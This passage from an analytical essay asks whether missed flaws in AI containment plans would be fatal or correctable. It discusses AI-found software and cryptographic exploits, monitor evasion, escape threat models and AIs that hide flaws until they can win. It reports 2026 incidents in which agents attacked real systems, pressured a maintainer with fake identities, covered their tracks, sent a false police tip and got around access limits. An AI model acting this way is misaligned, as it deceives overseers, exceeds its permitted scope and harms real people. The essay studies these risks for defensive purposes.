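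| A queen | Bullet (faster than blitz) | Nakamura | Drawn match |

These results should worry anyone who relies on a material advantage to contain a cleverer opponent. Kaufman says that when Leela starts a blitz game without a queen, a person now needs to be close to international master strength, about 2400, to break even. The grandmaster in the earlier estimate would therefore be only a slight favourite in blitz, far from certain to win easily. In Jerusalem, nobody beat Leela at rook odds with less than 97% accuracy, as measured by the playing site. Leela kept positions complicated until its opponents made mistakes, even though they had plenty of time to think.

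But the outcome still depended on the handicap. Only Xiong came out ahead among the masters and grandmasters who played more than 400 games at the slightly slower blitz speed in the queen-for-knight challenge. Time mattered too. At rook odds, Leela performed about 600 rating points better in blitz than in slow games, and Kaufman estimates that a 2400-rated player would break even in slow play. A forecast of who will win a game at odds therefore has to consider how many pieces are missing and how long the human gets to think, as well as who the better player is.

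Titotal concludes that a large enough advantage in resources will defeat any level of intelligence, and points out that an AI discovered early would still depend on people for electricity and computers. One reader replied that a superintelligence wouldn't let anyone discover it until it had made sure of winning. Another pointed out that computer opponents in strategy games often cheat at higher difficulty levels by starting with vastly more resources, and people still beat them. Titotal accepts that secret information, new technology and betrayal would help the more intelligent side in the real world.

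Chess can't settle this disagreement, because a player who starts without a queen doesn't get it back, while a contained AI might gain resources by earning money or winning over an employee. The engineer's team, however, can pause to study a suspicious action for a week, which chess players can't do. Anyone making the exploit argument needs to estimate how large the AI's handicap is and whether the AI could reduce it.

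### Three replies to a claimed adversary

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris says that to persuade him an apparent adversary isn't dangerous, someone would have to show that nothing is selecting for harmful actions, that no harmful action exists, or that harmful actions are too hard for the adversary to find. Each of these would contradict one of the three claims in the exploit argument.

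Someone who denies that anything is selecting for harmful actions is arguing that the AI wouldn't use an exploit, perhaps because it is aligned. But the exploit argument is supposed to help us judge whether developers can align such an AI. A critic who assumes the AI is misaligned, as Shlegeris did in his example of ten reviewers, can conclude only that safeguards are a poor substitute for alignment. That is a serious problem if alignment turns out to be hard for other reasons.

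The claim that no harmful action exists is easiest to defend when the AI can do very little. An AI that only plays noughts and crosses on a sealed machine has few options, but it also isn't useful.

Much of computer security depends on harmful actions being too hard to find, though this may sound like a weak defense against a superintelligence. An exploit exists for every encrypted message, since anyone who guesses the key can read it. But a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. At a trillion guesses a second, trying them all would take about ten billion billion years, and intelligence doesn't help anyone guess a random number. To read the message, a superintelligence would need to find a flaw in the cipher or get the key from someone who has it.

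Many exploits will be more ordinary than that. Yudkowsky has worried about an AI that uses unknown physics to escape from an isolated computer during training. Shlegeris gives this less weight because he thinks a misaligned AI would probably wait for its developers to connect it to the internet, which they will want to do to make money. If he is right, the engineer should spend less time on strange physics and more on who can decide to connect the machine, and when.

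### What Claude Mythos Preview found in software

Until 2026, people arguing about whether AIs could find overlooked exploits had to rely mostly on analogies. That year they got a great deal of direct evidence about software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of an Anthropic model that is unusually good at computer security. The researchers gave the model a program's source code on an isolated machine and asked it, in effect, to find a security flaw.

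The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw would let an attacker crash the machine remotely. The search took about a thousand attempts and cost less than $20,000. In a widely used video program, the model found a 16-year-old weakness that human reviewers and extensive automated testing had missed.

Anthropic then asked outside security firms to check a sample of the model's findings. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that by May 22, 2026, the firms had reviewed 1,900 of 23,019 candidate flaws and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%. By November 2, they had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 94.2%, according to Anthropic's (2026) dashboard, which covers other Claude models as well as Mythos Preview.

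These percentages probably overstate the quality of the whole list. Help Net Security reports a warning that the 1,900 were unlikely to be a random sample, so they may have been among the best candidates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that a "true positive" can be a flaw that was already reported or that the program's maintainers don't intend to fix. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found it odd that so few of the flaws had been patched, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. He also rejected the common belief that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models.

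Anthropic says it withholds details because criminals could use them before anyone fixes the flaws. It publishes a hash of each finding so outsiders can later check that it hasn't altered the finding. By November, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had reported to them. Schneier's doubt about whether Mythos is special matters little to the exploit argument, which is stronger if several models can find such flaws.

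A large ordinary program almost certainly contains some undiscovered flaw, and AIs can often find one. But a flaw isn't necessarily an exploit. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that of 1,752 flaws the model rated high or critical, reviewers confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as that severe. Help Net Security describes one that the model rated critical but the maintainers rated low, because an attacker would already need a privileged password to use it.

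Finding a flaw and using it also take different skills. Anthropic tested whether its models could turn known flaws in part of the Firefox browser into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview, a later model, succeeded 181 times out of 250. So if a company shows that today's model can't exploit a known weakness, that evidence may be out of date within months. Help Net Security reports that the test removed the browser's other protections, including the sandbox that isolates it from the rest of the computer, so the models didn't have to get through several safeguards in a row, as they would against the engineer's plan.

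People told the model to look for these flaws, so the results provide no evidence that an AI would attack its own safeguards without being asked.

### What it found in cryptography

Ordinary software is an easy target because its developers were mostly trying to make it work. Cryptographers design their systems to resist attack, then invite rivals to break them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports two results against this harder target.

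One concerned HAWK, a method for signing digital messages that its designers had entered in a US government competition. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Mythos Preview, working with a researcher who didn't specialize in that kind of cryptography, found a better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The attack halves HAWK's effective key strength. For the smallest version, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Attacking the larger versions is still impractical, and no one uses HAWK to protect real messages.

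The other concerned the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which protects much of the world's data. AES scrambles a message by repeating the same operation in rounds, ten of them in the version in question. Cryptographers often study versions with fewer rounds to see how close anyone is to breaking the full cipher. The model sped up the best previous attack on a seven-round version by 200 to 800 times. The full ten-round cipher has not been broken, and even the seven-round attack requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, which at a billion a second would take more than 90,000 times the age of the universe.

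After its first attempts on AES, the model reported that it had found nothing because there was nothing easy to find. The researcher told it to keep looking for something new, and several days later it had the improved attack. In the work on HAWK, one copy of the model dismissed the idea behind the attack as infeasible before another copy made it work. Failing to find an exploit is therefore weak evidence that none exists if the searchers gave up early. When a company tells the engineer that an AI has searched his plan and found no exploit, he should ask how long it searched and why it stopped.

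Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University who wasn't involved in the work, assessed both results on his blog, Cryptography Engineering. He takes the HAWK result seriously and expects it to end HAWK's chances of becoming a standard. He finds the AES result much less interesting because it modestly improves on an attack from 2013. He isn't sure how much of the speed-up is real, since nobody can run either attack in practice.

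Green is most concerned that the HAWK attack required no fundamentally new mathematics. It extended tools that cryptographers already had. Unlike the person puzzled by Yudkowsky's air conditioner, the experts had the knowledge they needed to find the attack but missed it. The result supports the reviewer argument at least as much as the exploit argument. It is also a reason for optimism, because defenders could have used the same AI to find the attack before anyone relied on HAWK.

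AIs have found something new in other schemes besides HAWK. *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026) describes a benchmark of 191 code-breaking tasks. Five leading models each broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes that people already knew how to break in practice, as well as between 6 and 12 full-strength schemes for which nobody had published a practical attack. Bernstein's count of broken designs in an earlier competition suggests that there were plenty of such flaws to find.

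Green explains that AES has held up better because the designer of a cipher like it can make it as messy as possible. A signature scheme like HAWK belongs to public-key cryptography, which needs a neat mathematical structure that the key's owner can use as a secret shortcut. Attackers can sometimes use that structure too. So the chance that an exploit exists depends on the system's design, not the attacker's intelligence.

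### What a machine-checked proof rules out

The strongest way to argue that no exploit exists is to prove it. In a machine-checked proof, someone writes the claim in a formal language, and a program such as Lean checks that every step follows from the axioms or earlier steps. For example, one could prove that a player who follows certain rules never loses at noughts and crosses. The proof would cover every possible game, including those that nobody has tested. A superintelligence couldn't beat that player on the board because no winning sequence of moves exists, just as no largest prime number exists.

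Formal proof checking can catch errors that careful experts miss when reading. The code-breaking benchmark turned up an apparently unknown error in the published security proof of an encryption scheme called KINDI. A proof checker would reject a proof with a faulty step, however convincing it looked to reviewers, so formal proof is also a good defence against an AI that has learned to write persuasive but mistaken arguments.

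But the proof only covers the claim as written. Suppose the engineer proves that a filter never passes a message containing any word on a banned list. The theorem holds for every possible message, including messages too clever for him to understand. An AI could still get forbidden instructions past the filter by using other words, because the theorem doesn't cover meaning, which is what the engineer cares about. Green makes the same point about cryptographic proofs in Lean, which are very sensitive to how the theorem is stated and often need a human expert to check the statement.

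Nobody knows how to state many safety claims precisely enough to prove them. "This program never reads that file" is precise enough, but "This AI never manipulates anyone" isn't, because nobody can define manipulation in terms of the numbers inside a neural network. A team could prove a simpler claim and give it the same name, but that would be worse than having no proof if people then stopped looking for manipulation.

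Even a well-chosen statement describes a mathematical model of a machine. A proof that an encryption program gives the right output is still valid if the program's running time reveals its secrets, as it did in some of the software Bernstein describes. The engineer could add running time to the model and prove a stronger theorem, but someone might still learn the secret from the machine's power consumption. Arbital's computer that turns its circuits into a radio is an extreme case of the same problem, since a proof about the game doesn't cover radio waves.

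One of Mythos Preview's findings involved this kind of gap. Some programming languages guarantee that a program can't access memory it shouldn't, but programs that control hardware usually need a few sections where the programmer switches the guarantee off. Carlini and colleagues report that the model found a flaw in one of those sections, in software that cloud companies use to keep their customers' programs separate. The guarantee held wherever it applied, and the model couldn't turn the flaw into a working exploit.

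Proofs can be useful even though every safeguard exists in the physical world, where no model is complete. A pessimist who concludes from this that they are useless repeats the slip from "might" to "must", because the AI can use an omission only if it can affect or observe whatever is missing. Heat from a processor could leak information, for example, but only to something that can measure the heat. A good proof gives reviewers a shorter list of assumptions to check, as storing hashes instead of passwords did for Yudkowsky's programmer.

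### Are safeguards more like AES, HAWK or ordinary software?

Ordinary software runs the engineer's isolated machine, his monitoring model and his shutdown command. After the findings of 2026, he should assume, based on thousands of confirmed cases, that this software contains serious unreported flaws. He still has to find out whether the AI could reach any of them, since a flaw in a web browser doesn't help an AI on a machine that has no browser.

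The monitoring model is harder to assess than ordinary software. A programmer can usually say what a program is meant to do, but nobody has an exact description of what the monitor should flag, and nobody designed its internal workings line by line. It missed only three of the two thousand planted violations, which is reassuring about similar violations but much less so about an AI that searches for the rare messages it misses.

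A new alignment method with an elegant theory behind it is more like HAWK. Perhaps a few dozen people have studied it closely, and they like it partly because it would be cheaper than the alternatives. If nobody finds a serious problem in a year or two, they may start to trust it. HAWK's history suggests that they should be careful, especially if nobody has yet used a capable AI to try to break the new method.

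Very little in alignment resembles AES. The cipher has a short, exact description, and experts have attacked it for 25 years. Its job is also easier, because it can treat everyone without the key the same way, while a safeguard on a useful AI must allow good work and stop bad work, often when nobody can define the difference. But some parts of the engineer's plan could come closer to AES. He could encrypt the files that contain the model, and use a well-studied signature scheme so that only authorised staff can change the monitor's settings. An AI would then find it easier to deceive the staff than to break the cryptography, so he would know to concentrate on preventing that deception.

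The engineer could also copy the way cryptographers study AES with fewer rounds. Their best attacks reach seven rounds out of ten, which gives them a rough measure of the safety margin and an early warning if it shrinks. He could weaken his monitor, for example by letting it read only part of each message, and ask a team with the best available AI to get a forbidden message past it. Suppose the team succeeds when the monitor reads a tenth of the text but fails when it reads a fifth or more. The full monitor would then have some margin against that team. If the next AI succeeds at four-fifths, the margin has nearly gone, and the critic can point to a measured decline even though nobody has found an exploit in the full system.

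## Ask whether a missed flaw would be fatal or could be corrected

The engineer suffers only a minor setback if his testers get a forbidden message past his full-strength monitor, and their report is useful to him. But if the AI gets one past the monitor after deployment, the outcome depends on whether anyone can still correct the problem.

In the invented figures used earlier, half of all plans contain a fatal flaw and reviewers miss 40% of those flaws, so 20 out of 100 plans go ahead with a flaw that would lead to catastrophe if nobody fixed it. If staff repair nine in ten of these flaws in time, 2 plans end in catastrophe. If they repair only one in ten, 18 do, even though reviewers miss the same share of flaws in both cases.

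P(catastrophe) = flaw rate × miss rate × P(nobody fixes the flaw in time | missed)

Someone who goes straight from "the reviewers missed it" to "we all die" has set the last term to 1.

### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason to put it close to 1, in a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote. Up to a certain point, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people changing its goals, but after that it could do both. Engineers can test their methods only on the weak AI, but the methods have to work on the strong one the first time, because nobody would survive to fix a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares call this gap the central difficulty in aligning superintelligence.

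Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp line. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off like a tool, but can't easily take over the world. If people used genetic engineering to make each generation smarter, the enhanced humans might eventually be able to defeat everyone else, but people would have many generations to notice problems and change course. Barnett and colleagues expect AIs to pass through a similar middle stage. They also cite OpenAI's models, which became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and patched it.

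Even if AI progress is gradual, there is still a first critical try, when a system first becomes capable enough for a missed flaw to be fatal. But developers will probably have seen weaker systems try and fail to cause the same harm, so they will have had time to correct the flaw. Pessimists worry about a system that has worked out that failed attempts lead to correction, and so waits until it is capable enough to succeed.

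Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with people raising captive dragons that mean them harm. It would hardly matter how slowly the dragons grew, because they would attack once they were mature. Barnett and colleagues answer that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slower growth would make them safer. It probably would if some dragons attacked too early, or if the keepers used the extra years to learn to read dragons' minds, but not if every dragon waited until it was mature and no keeper could detect the threat.

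The record from GPT-1 to GPT-5 doesn't show whether a missed flaw in AI would be fatal or could be corrected, because OpenAI patched problems that people had noticed, and Wentworth's argument for working on the bad cases is about problems they don't notice. Microsoft is an imperfect comparison too, because its employees can refuse orders or call the police, while thousands of copies of one AI might all go along with a plan.

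Some flaws don't appear early even though nothing is hiding them. Steam pumps stand still, so people used them for decades without learning how to stop a steam-powered vehicle.

### A first try can have rehearsals

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano agrees that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. He thinks Yudkowsky often conflates the two claims. Researchers can, for example, produce small-scale versions of alignment failures and see which methods fix them. Christiano worries more that nothing forces companies to do this work, since they can build a powerful AI without solving the problem. He therefore thinks the first critical try makes the problem much harder for institutions than for science.

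The lives of the two astronauts on the first Moon landing depended on its success. Two months earlier, the crew of Apollo 10 had flown most of the same mission, descending to about 15 kilometres above the surface before turning back. They couldn't rehearse the touchdown itself, but they left much less for Apollo 11 to do for the first time. Rehearsals may be less reliable for AI developers than they were for Apollo, because an AI system could behave better in tests than in real use.

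To illustrate how much the rehearsals matter, suppose an alignment method starts with ten serious flaws. Each has the same independent chance of showing up in AIs too weak to do irreversible harm, and developers fix every flaw that shows up.

| Chance that each flaw shows up early | Chance of survival if any remaining flaw is fatal | Chance of survival if each remaining flaw has a 10% chance of being fatal |
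|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 60% |
| 80% | 11% | 82% |
| 98% | 82% | 98% |

Every figure in the table assumes a first critical try, but the figures range from near-certain death to near-certain survival. People who agree that there will be only one critical try can therefore still disagree greatly about the danger. They should be arguing about what share of a powerful AI's problems would already have occurred in a weaker one, and how many of the remaining flaws would be fatal.

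The 11% figure also assumes that the flaws show up independently. If all ten either show up together or stay hidden together, with an 80% chance of showing up, the figure rises to 80%, because there is one chance of failure instead of ten separate ones. An AI that hides all its flaws until it can win is a case of this kind, so the pessimist needs to argue that such hiding is likely.

### Could careful iteration reach a correctable AI?

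Harms examines a favourable version of these rehearsals in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, where he puts the chance of success at roughly 11%. He imagines an AI about as capable as a thousand very clever people working together at high speed. It thinks in words people can read, specialists study its internal workings, and the security staff are eager to find holes in its containment. Its training rewards it for shutting down when told to and for reporting any copy of itself that suggests a plot. Three people check every training example.

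Mistakes get through anyway, so the AI learns a slightly wrong idea of what accepting correction means. It behaves well in familiar situations but might behave very badly in unfamiliar ones. Harms asks whether the team could use this flawed AI to build a fully correctable one.

He says the flaw might survive the attempt in a subtle form, because training punishes obvious plotting. The AI might learn to write reassuring accounts of how correctable it is, or nudge the staff towards its own mistaken idea of correction, without forming a plan to deceive them.

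Harms still has some hope. Watchful staff might notice a sudden jump in ability and stop. Being correctable may also be a simpler target than the whole of human values. If the AI proposed an answer to a philosophical question about correction, the team could use paraphrasing programs to remove any manipulative wording before sceptical philosophers read it. The work can continue as long as the AI accepts correction in the laboratory, the setting its training covered best.

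Whether a missed flaw can be corrected depends largely on whether each round of work makes it smaller. If every round removes 30% of the flaw, about 3% is left after ten rounds. If every round makes it 10% worse because the AI persuades its teachers a little, the flaw is 2.6 times as large after ten rounds, though the team may think it is making excellent progress.

Wentworth thinks such a team wouldn't know which of these was happening. He argues that when people can't measure what they care about and measure something easier instead, they are usually wrong about how the two are related and would do better to ignore the result. Harms had asked whether plenty of fields make progress despite similar problems. Wentworth answers that the successful fields avoid these problems, for example by selling to customers who can recognise a bad product, while the rest mostly stall or fake progress.

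Taken literally, Wentworth's advice implies that indirect tests provide no evidence at all (a likelihood ratio of 1), which is too strong. A thermometer is an indirect test for infection, and doctors trust it because they have compared its readings with many patients whose infections they confirmed in other ways. Nobody has a similar set of AIs already known to be correctable or not. Researchers could start to build one by deliberately training hidden flaws into some models, then checking whether a team that isn't told which models are flawed can identify them. If the team did no better than chance, that would support Wentworth.

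### Is one mistake enough?

The syllogism about alignment as a large engineering task depends on the assumption that a single mistake leaves an AI unaligned. Most engineered systems can tolerate some mistakes. The Hubble Space Telescope reached orbit in 1990 with a main mirror that its makers had carefully polished to the wrong shape. Three years later, astronauts installed mirrors that corrected the blur. NASA had no chance to repair the Mars spacecraft it lost over a mix-up of units. Experts missed the error in both cases, but Hubble's designers had planned for astronauts to visit it.

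A pessimist can fairly reply that engineers build in tolerance for failures they know about, usually after seeing some. Spare capacity can also protect a bridge against an accident such as a cracked beam, but similar safeguards may do little against a misaligned AI if it would search for weaknesses.

Neural networks can tolerate random mistakes in their training, but they learn consistent ones. Suppose people grade an AI's answers and get 10% of the grades wrong at random. Good answers still earn a reward 90% of the time and bad ones 10% of the time, so training pushes mostly in the right direction. If the graders instead prefer flattery, the AI will learn to flatter, and collecting more grades from them won't help. The number of mistakes matters less than whether they all push the same way. Deep learning has often worked despite errors, which is reassuring about random ones, but the AI in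 Harms's story has a problem because its teachers share a misunderstanding.

Mistakes also differ in whether developers can correct them later. They can fix an AI that is slightly too eager to please if it lets them retrain it, but a single error in an AI with nearly perfect values could become permanent if the AI resists retraining. This suggests a narrower premise than the syllogism's, namely that a mistake could be fatal if it makes an AI resist correction and the AI is powerful enough to succeed. Developers who accept that premise have good reason to put extra effort into keeping AIs correctable, and less reason to despair over other flaws.

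### A test that spread beyond the laboratory

Failures in 2026 showed how missed flaws come to light and what stops them. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing AI agents on a hacking exercise in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the exercise in 10 of 122 runs and acted against real people and organisations. Nine of those runs used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and one used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

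AISI's experts had created the conditions that allowed this. They had switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure what the models could do, and left internet access on so that agents could download tools. They had judged that risk acceptable for earlier models and, by their own account, did not revisit that judgment soon enough as models improved. This was a small example of the gap between before and after, because a decision that had worked for weaker AIs failed for a stronger one. The failure was survivable, and AISI is now changing its methods.

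The unsanctioned activity began on July 25. Staff had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise in real time, but on the morning of July 28, general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff shut down every run within an hour. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The maintainer had refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious had opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI says that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

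Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. This could make the flaw harder to correct, because someone monitoring the model's reasoning could accept its excuse and let the attack continue.

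### The false police tip

Other misses took much longer to discover. On July 18, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model's submission, which claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, though the page contained no description. Anthropic's instructions had prohibited purchases, new accounts and destructive submissions, but not filling in forms.

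Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its browsing tool. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. It has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such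 behaviour.

An older incident went undetected for even longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave it access. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and in August the company found the fourth case, from January, in that set.

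It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Finding all four known incidents is encouraging, but a search that catches only 70% of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time. The known incidents may also be easier to find than average, since earlier searches had found them.

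| Incident | Began | Someone noticed | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking exercise | July 25 | July 28 | A maintainer refused the code, and staff stopped the runs |
| False police tip | July 18 | By October 7 | The website's records marked it as spam |
| Fourth break-in by Claude | January | August | The model kept to the exercise it had been given |

### What each side can take from the incidents

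A pessimist can point out that competent people missed something every time. AISI had an outdated view of the risk, Anthropic's instructions left out forms, and its first search left out transcripts. People took days or months to notice. The AISI agent set off the alarm by using Tor, and a more careful agent might have found a route that didn't. Much of the protection came from a volunteer's good judgment and a spam label, and a safety plan for superintelligence wouldn't rely on either.

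An optimist can point out that people found the flaws they had missed and are fixing them. AISI is adding network controls and monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. No agent tried to break out of AISI's isolated test machines. Anthropic reports that in its own four incidents, Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions, and in some cases it tried to stop the task. On Barnett and colleagues' continuum, we should expect embarrassing failures like these while AIs are still weak enough for people to correct them.

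The lack of lasting harm barely favours either side. Neither expected these models to be capable of killing everyone, so the lack of harm was about equally likely on both views. The failures themselves are evidence against the view that AIs would show no troubling behaviour before they became unstoppable, and against the view that ordinary training had already taught models to respect limits on what they may do.

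The delays are more useful, because a recovery plan depends on how quickly people notice a flaw. But they may make detection look faster than it is, since any list of known incidents leaves out the ones that nobody has noticed yet, which are the slowest to detect.

### What makes a miss recoverable

People can recover from a missed flaw if

time to notice + time to respond < time until the harm becomes irreversible

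The engineer has told the critic that his staff can shut the model down within a minute, but that minute starts only once they notice a problem. If they take three days to notice, as AISI did, the model runs for three days and a minute, so a faster switch would barely help. The engineer should measure how long his staff take to notice.

He can check four features of his plan before deployment.

| A miss is easier to correct if it is | The engineer can check by | A warning sign |
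|---|---|---|
| Visible | Planting violations without telling the staff, and timing how long they take to report them | Staff learn of a problem from an outsider |
| Slow | Asking testers how much damage they could do with the model's access in an hour, a day and a week | The worst damage takes less time than staff need to notice |
| Reversible | Wiping a test system and restoring it from backups | The model can publish secrets or send money abroad |
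| Limited in reach | Listing every account, machine and person that the model and its copies can affect | Copies can leave messages or passwords for one another |

His two thousand fake violations test only part of visibility, because they don't show how quickly a person reads a flag and acts on it. He could check that by planting another at three in the morning on a public holiday.

Reach can also grow during an incident. In AISI's exercise, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for using accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. Stopping the first agent wouldn't have removed them. A flaw in a widely used model has wide reach from the start, because every copy has it.

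The four features can disappear together. An AI that copies itself to machines outside the company becomes harder to see, impossible to recall and free to work at its own speed. The engineer shouldn't treat the features as four independent chances to correct a mistake, just as Yudkowsky's programmer shouldn't count seven hidden keys as seven locks. He could add extra protection wherever one failure would remove several features at once, such as around access to the files that contain the model.

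The critic could ask him to list every irreversible thing the model could do before his staff noticed. If the list is short and the items are minor, a missed flaw in this plan would probably cause trouble but be correctable. He can write a fairly good list for today's model by giving a strong team the same access as the model and seeing what they can do. Nobody knows how to write such a list for a superintelligence, so her case for treating a missed flaw as fatal is much stronger for that kind of system.

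## Restate the argument so that evidence can change it

The critic can keep her suspicion that the reviewers missed something, but she should put it in a form that a test could count against. Her remark leaves out which flaw she means, what it would do and when, so the plan could run safely for ten years without contradicting her. A better version has five blanks:

> By [date], [plan] will lead to [consequence], because it contains [kind of flaw] that [reviewers] missed.

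Once she has filled in the blanks, she splits the claim into steps and gives each one a probability, assuming the earlier steps have happened. Before anyone runs a test, she also writes down what result would raise each probability and what result would lower it.

She can name a kind of flaw without having found an example of it. For instance, she can claim that some message would fool the monitor even if she can't write one, and testers can then try to write it. A claim about a specific kind of flaw is less likely to be true than the claim that something is wrong somewhere, but if she has several kinds in mind, she can make a separate claim for each.

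### The engineer's plan, step by step

Suppose she fills in the blanks like this. By the end of 2027, the engineer's plan will lead to copies of the model running outside the company, where nobody can recall them. This will happen because the model could use messages the monitor doesn't flag to persuade an employee to connect its machine to the internet, and the company's five reviewers missed this.

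The claim has four steps. The ranges are invented, but the company could base real ones on records of past reviews, checks for selection pressure, searches for exploits, and how long staff take to notice problems.

| Step | Probability, given the steps above it | Would raise it | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan has a fatal flaw of this kind | 0.3 to 0.7 | Testers playing the model talk an employee into connecting a dummy machine | They fail after two weeks of trying |
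| The reviewers miss it | 0.2 to 0.6 | They miss more than ten of twenty similar flaws planted in other plans | They miss three or fewer |
| The model acts on it by the end of 2027 | 0.3 to 0.9 | In realistic simulations, the model tries to get itself connected | It reports the opportunity to staff |
| The harm becomes irreversible | 0.1 to 0.8 | In a surprise drill, testers copy a dummy file out before staff stop them | Staff stop them in time |

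If the testers talk an employee into connecting the machine, the engineer will repair the plan, and the critic will have to estimate how likely the repaired version is to fail. The repair removes one flaw, but the discovery of that flaw is a reason to suspect others like it. She should decide before the test how much weight to give each consideration, because otherwise she could treat any result as support for her view.

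The probability of the whole claim is

P = P(flaw) × P(missed | flaw) × P(acts | flaw, missed) × P(irreversible | flaw, missed, acts)

Multiplying the lowest figures for each step gives 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1, or about 0.2%. Multiplying the highest gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 30%. The midpoints give 5.4%. Two people could each sound reasonable at every step, even if one arrives at 0.2% and the other at 30%.

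The next table shows how much each step contributes to the spread when its probability varies across its range and the others stay at their midpoints.

| Probability that varies | Lowest total | Highest total |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal flaw | 3.2% | 7.6% |
| Missed | 2.7% | 8.1% |
| Acted on | 2.7% | 8.1% |
| Irreversible | 1.2% | 9.6% |

Irreversibility contributes most to the range of the critic's total because its highest value is eight times its lowest, so the surprise drill is probably the most useful test. Suppose she thinks the staff are equally likely to be fast or slow, and that copies have a 0.1 chance of getting away from fast staff and a 0.8 chance of getting away from slow staff. She expects fast staff to pass the drill 90% of the time and slow staff to pass it 20% of the time. A pass would lower her total from 5.4% to 2.7%, and a failure would raise it to 8.7%. An equally reliable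 test of whether the plan has a fatal flaw would move the total only to 4.0% or 7.1%. The company might still run that test first if it is much cheaper.

The priorities depend on the AI. For a superintelligence, the critic might put irreversibility between 0.7 and 1. If the other ranges stayed the same, the total would run from 1.3% to 38%, and irreversibility would contribute least to the spread. Evidence about the reviewers and about what the AI would do would then be more useful than a drill, which could hardly imitate a superintelligence anyway.

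The claim also covers only the escape of the copies. A critic who thinks the escaped copies would kill everyone needs to argue for that separately, with its own probability and evidence.

### The conversation again

The engineer presents the same plan and answers the same questions, and the critic still can't find a flaw in it. This time the critic says she is worried that the model could talk someone into connecting it, and that nobody would notice until it was too late. She gives the four steps probabilities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7, which multiply to about 15%.

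The engineer would have said 0.4, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, which multiply to 0.4%. They could argue about the reviewers, but they disagree most about whether staff would react in time, where her figure is seven times his. He points out that the staff have rehearsed, but when she asks about the rehearsal, it turns out that they knew it was coming.

So they agree to hold a drill at two in the morning on a Saturday, and they write down beforehand what they will conclude from each result. If the staff stop the copying, she will lower her 0.7 to 0.4. If the staff fail, she will raise it to 0.8 and he will raise his 0.1 to 0.55. His estimate would rise more because he is so confident that the staff will succeed.

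The staff fail the test because nobody reads the monitor's flag until morning, though it flagged the copying within seconds. His total rises to 2.2% and hers to about 17%, so her estimate is now about eight times his instead of 37 times. He starts work on an automatic cut-off. She still opposes the launch, and 17% is a good reason to, but now he has something he can check. They will probably test the reviewers next.

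### Does multiplying steps understate the risk?

Many people who worry about AI distrust this kind of calculation. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six things that Donald Trump had to do to become the Republican presidential nominee and gave each a 50% chance, for a total of about 2%. By the following March, Trump had done the first four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would manage the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%, and he won the nomination. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* uses this case to describe what goes wrong when people multiply the probabilities of a series of steps.

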